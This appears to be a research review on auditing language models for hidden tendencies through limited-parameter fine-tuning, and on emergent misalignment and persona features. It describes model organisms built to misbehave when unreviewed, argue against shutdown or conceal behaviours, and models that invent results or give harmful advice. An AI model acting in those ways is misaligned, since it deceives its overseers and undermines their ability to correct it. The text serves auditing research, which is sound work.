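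| Factor on the odds | Starts at 1 in 1,000 | Starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 99% |

The two models differ only after training of intermediate strength. Neither learns anything if too few parameters are trainable, and if all of the parameters are trainable, the blatant examples are enough to make the behaviour common in both.

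These fractions amount to far more than the 10 to 100 random parameters that can bring out part of a capability. Even 5% of a LoRA adapter for a model with 27 billion parameters contains millions of parameters, enough to store a complete description of the behaviour. The evidence for an existing tendency therefore comes from the comparison with the controls, not from the size of the intervention.

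### Models with planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues first made five model organisms, which are models given a known property so that researchers can test methods for finding it. Each was a copy of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved in one particular way when the system prompt implied that nobody would review its answers. For example, one ignored dangers the user had mentioned, and another argued against being shut down. Each had a control that was trained on the same prompts but learned to always answer well.

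The researchers then trained both models in each pair on 450 blatant examples of the hidden behaviour, without any prompt about reviewing. With 5% of the parameters trainable, the model organism learned faster than its control in all five pairs. The gap was widest at 3–10% of the parameters for four of the behaviours. For the fifth, stopping partway through a list of tasks, it was widest at 10–50%.

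An auditor usually won't have such a well-matched control, so the team also trained every model organism on all five behaviours. With only 5% of the parameters trained, four of the five models nearly matched full fine-tuning on their own hidden behaviour and on no other. None of the models learned to abandon lists, not even the one that already had this tendency, and a miss like this would be serious in a real audit.

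Ten other methods of uncovering the hidden behaviours did no better on the model organisms than on the controls. These methods were mostly attempts to get the models to describe and explain their own misbehaviour, for example by starting the model's answer with a confession. None used a system prompt saying that nobody would review the answers, which would have triggered the behaviour directly. The result is evidence that the models don't readily confess, but it doesn't show that prompting can't expose them.

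The second test used AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess them. The fine-tuning examples showed related behaviours rather than the hidden ones themselves. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when a user mentions a specific law, so it was fine-tuned on examples of dismissing safety reviews and calling for rapid deployment. Another invents citations on AI safety, and it was fine-tuned on examples of adding a wrong author to a reference the user had supplied.

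All seven AuditBench models learned the related behaviour more readily than ordinary Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when 10–20% of the adapter was trainable. However, the researchers had started with 13 models and kept only those that clearly misbehaved when given a suitable trigger, so the results are little evidence about weaker tendencies. The control is also less well matched than before, because ordinary Qwen3-14B had not had the AuditBench models' extra training. That training could have made those models easier to change in general, which would explain some of the difference.

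### Distress in Gemma and invented results in Qwen

Nobody planted the behaviours in the last two tests. Gemma3-27b-it, an assistant model from Google, tends to express distress when it fails repeatedly over several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned it on 450 distressed attempts at puzzles and did the same with Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which don't show this tendency. With only 15–25% of the adapter trained, Gemma expressed about as much distress as it did with the whole adapter trained, while the other two expressed much less than they did with the whole adapter trained.

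Gemma was also trained to answer in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. At 5% of the adapter, its distress score rose from 15 to 35 out of 100, while the scores for Greek and birds stayed below 1.

The paper's main measure, recovered elicitability, is

recovered elicitability = score with a fraction trained / score with everything trained

Unlike performance gap recovered, recovered elicitability does not subtract the starting score. Gemma's distress score started at 15 and reached 35 in the 5% run and 39 after full training. The 5% run therefore has a recovered elicitability of about 0.89 and a performance gap recovered of (35 − 15) / (39 − 15), or 0.83. A run that changed nothing would have a recovered elicitability of 0.38 and a performance gap recovered of zero. Recovered elicitability may be useful for detecting a tendency, but it doesn't measure learning speed, because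 a model that starts with more of a behaviour can score higher without learning it faster.

Both measures also depend on when training stops. With the whole adapter trainable, Gemma's distress peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell. Using the peak as the standard would lower the two figures to 0.57 and 0.43.

The starting score hardly matters in the other test, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored at most 1 out of 100 on every behaviour before training. Other researchers had used an automated search to find prompts that make this model claim to have run code when it had not. About a million attempts to make it lash out in anger failed, as did about 920,000 attempts to make it recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples of each behaviour. With 5% of the adapter trainable, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for invented code results and 0.00 for the two controls,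 anger and drug recommendations. Anger first appeared at 10% and drug recommendations at 15%.

The agreement with an independent search is the best evidence for the method on a model that nobody had tampered with. But the behaviours differ in more than how often Qwen shows them. Pretending to have run code is a small change to an ordinary answer about programming, while recommending hard drugs goes against what developers usually train assistants to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote the examples of invented code results, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other two sets. Running the same three sets on a model that doesn't invent results would show how much these differences matter.

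### Using the test in an audit

An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, so limited-parameter fine-tuning can't uncover a problem nobody has thought of. The AuditBench results show that the examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly, but Kane and colleagues don't know how close they have to be. The method also doesn't reveal which situations trigger the behaviour.

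The method's error rates are also unknown. The researchers tried many fractions and looked for those that separated models they already knew to be different. The best range varied from 3–10% to 10–50%, and an auditor who didn't know whether the models differed would have to decide in advance which fractions to trust. Estimating the rate of false alarms fairly would require testing many pairs of models and behaviours with no hidden tendency, using a rule fixed beforehand. The researchers have also not compared the method with other auditing tools under realistic conditions.

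### Narrow training that brings out broad misbehaviour

In limited-parameter fine-tuning, the examples show the behaviour the auditor is looking for, but training on one narrow fault can also bring out faults that never appear in the examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

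The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code itself can't be the whole cause.

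Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

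Wang and colleagues also used rewards to train o3-mini, a reasoning model. The grader gave higher scores to inaccurate answers, and the model became broadly misaligned too. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented.

The change is also small when measured in bits. Raising the probability of a misaligned answer to a question from 1 in 10,000 to 20% corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.9 bits on that question.

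### How much training causes the change, and how much reverses it

Misalignment can appear with fewer than six thousand incorrect examples. Wang and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed and mixed correct answers with incorrect ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 1,500 examples, but for code it took 75%. Fewer incorrect examples might be enough on their own, because the correct ones may have counteracted them. The choice of examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that one selected 5% of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%.

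Training a small number of parameters can also be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues did so with a rank-one LoRA addition to a single weight matrix. They also caused emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

The change can also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples, although they report 120. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on the same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code.

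Retraining on health advice can hardly have taught GPT-4o from scratch to behave well on unrelated questions, so it must have restored the original assistant's behaviour. But the recovery was incomplete. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

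The number of examples needed to reverse misalignment can depend on something as superficial as answer length, so very fast reversals should be interpreted with caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, and they attribute most of the apparent speed and permanence of the recovery to the difference in length. This doesn't explain OpenAI's result, which used other data and another model.

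### A character learned in pretraining

One explanation for how training on bad car advice could lead a model to suggest bank robbery is that pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes this as the persona selection model. On this account, insecure code is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards such characters and makes it more likely to say the other things they tend to say.

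This resembles the Bayesian account of examples in a prompt, except that the model infers a character instead of a topic. It also explains why the security course made a difference. A helpful teacher would write insecure code if a student asked for it, so the code is no longer evidence of bad intent.

But the comparison with Bayes' rule is loose. If each example were 1% more probable under a malicious character, 6,000 examples would multiply the odds by about 10²⁶, and the model should misbehave nearly all the time, which it doesn't. A character who writes bad code but is otherwise decent would also explain the data, so the account needs a reason why fine-tuning doesn't produce that character instead. Anna Soligo and colleagues have argued that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one task, which would provide one.

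Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity as it processed pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the others respond to sarcasm.

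Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and weakening the feature in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This is better evidence that the tendency was already present than the feature's increased activity after fine-tuning. The features all came from the original model, so the method could only describe fine-tuning as a change in existing features, even if the training had also created something new. Steering the original model avoids this problem because the model gave misaligned answers using only what it already contained.

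The feature also served as an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Like limited-parameter fine-tuning, it revealed a difference that sampling answers had not.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering on four open models. Fine-tuning on bad advice had produced misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced them 62% of the time. However, only about a fifth of the features they selected caused misalignment when strengthened, and randomly chosen features almost never did.

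They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents mostly made the models incoherent and did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the team had turned the documents into answers to questions. New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents worked better, with up to 10.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. One interpretation the team offers is that fine-tuning connects an existing character to the role of the assistant. On this view, the model has to learn that the assistant is a villain, not just read about one. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that assistant models learn more easily from text written by other models.

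The most direct test of whether the character has to exist beforehand comes from Nadaf. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. He fixed these directions before any harmful fine-tuning and then intervened on them:

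| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| The same, with the reckless–cautious directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, with those directions strengthened | up to 45.4% |

The fine-tuning seems to have needed these directions to produce broad misalignment. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the removal may have blocked bad answers of every kind, rather than just their spread to other subjects. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

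In the same study, 1.8–5.2% of this model's answers were misaligned after Nadaf fine-tuned it on insecure code, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the version presented as teaching material. This result fits poorly with the character account, under which the teaching version should have had less effect.

All these experiments started from models that had already been trained as assistants, so they show that the harmful features existed before the narrow fine-tuning, but not that the features came from pretraining. The web documents make a pretraining origin likely. So does OpenAI's finding that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned in much the same way, because it means the features probably don't come from training a model to refuse harmful requests.

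### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that no change of character is needed to explain emergent misalignment. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each test prompt was to the training examples. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. On this view, bad behaviour spreads from the training examples to similar prompts, as any other learned behaviour would. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

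The correlation is probably less impressive than it looks. It comes from the network layer that gave the best result, and apparently from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. In three of the four datasets, prompts that allowed freer answers were also closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful reply.

Li and colleagues have a stronger argument against a single evil character. They extracted a direction for misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, then removed it from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered them to 1.3%. If both kinds of training had selected the same character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate. The team also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping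 the content the same, and the code versions produced misalignment rates 52.5% lower on average.

They also told ordinary models to act evil and found no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness. This is some evidence that fine-tuning does something different from prompting, although one of the four models, Olmo, showed as strong a relationship with the prompt as with fine-tuning. The result doesn't rule out a character that appears more in some situations than in others, as a person's does.

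Models fine-tuned on different datasets misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that a single misalignment rate can hide large differences in which behaviours change. Several characters, or a mixture of features, would fit these findings better than a single villainous character.

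Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent when the same character was asked the same question again. Scores on a general knowledge test did not clearly fall, so the damage seems fairly specific. But training on secure code caused much of it, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code is insecure.

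Training on harmless data can also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used insecure code. Some emergent misalignment may therefore be a response to odd training data in general rather than to signs of bad intent.

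These explanations differ on what fine-tuning selects and how far the effect spreads, but none requires fine-tuning to teach the model how to misbehave. The steering results are the clearest evidence that such teaching is unnecessary, because steering produced the misbehaviour without any harmful training examples.
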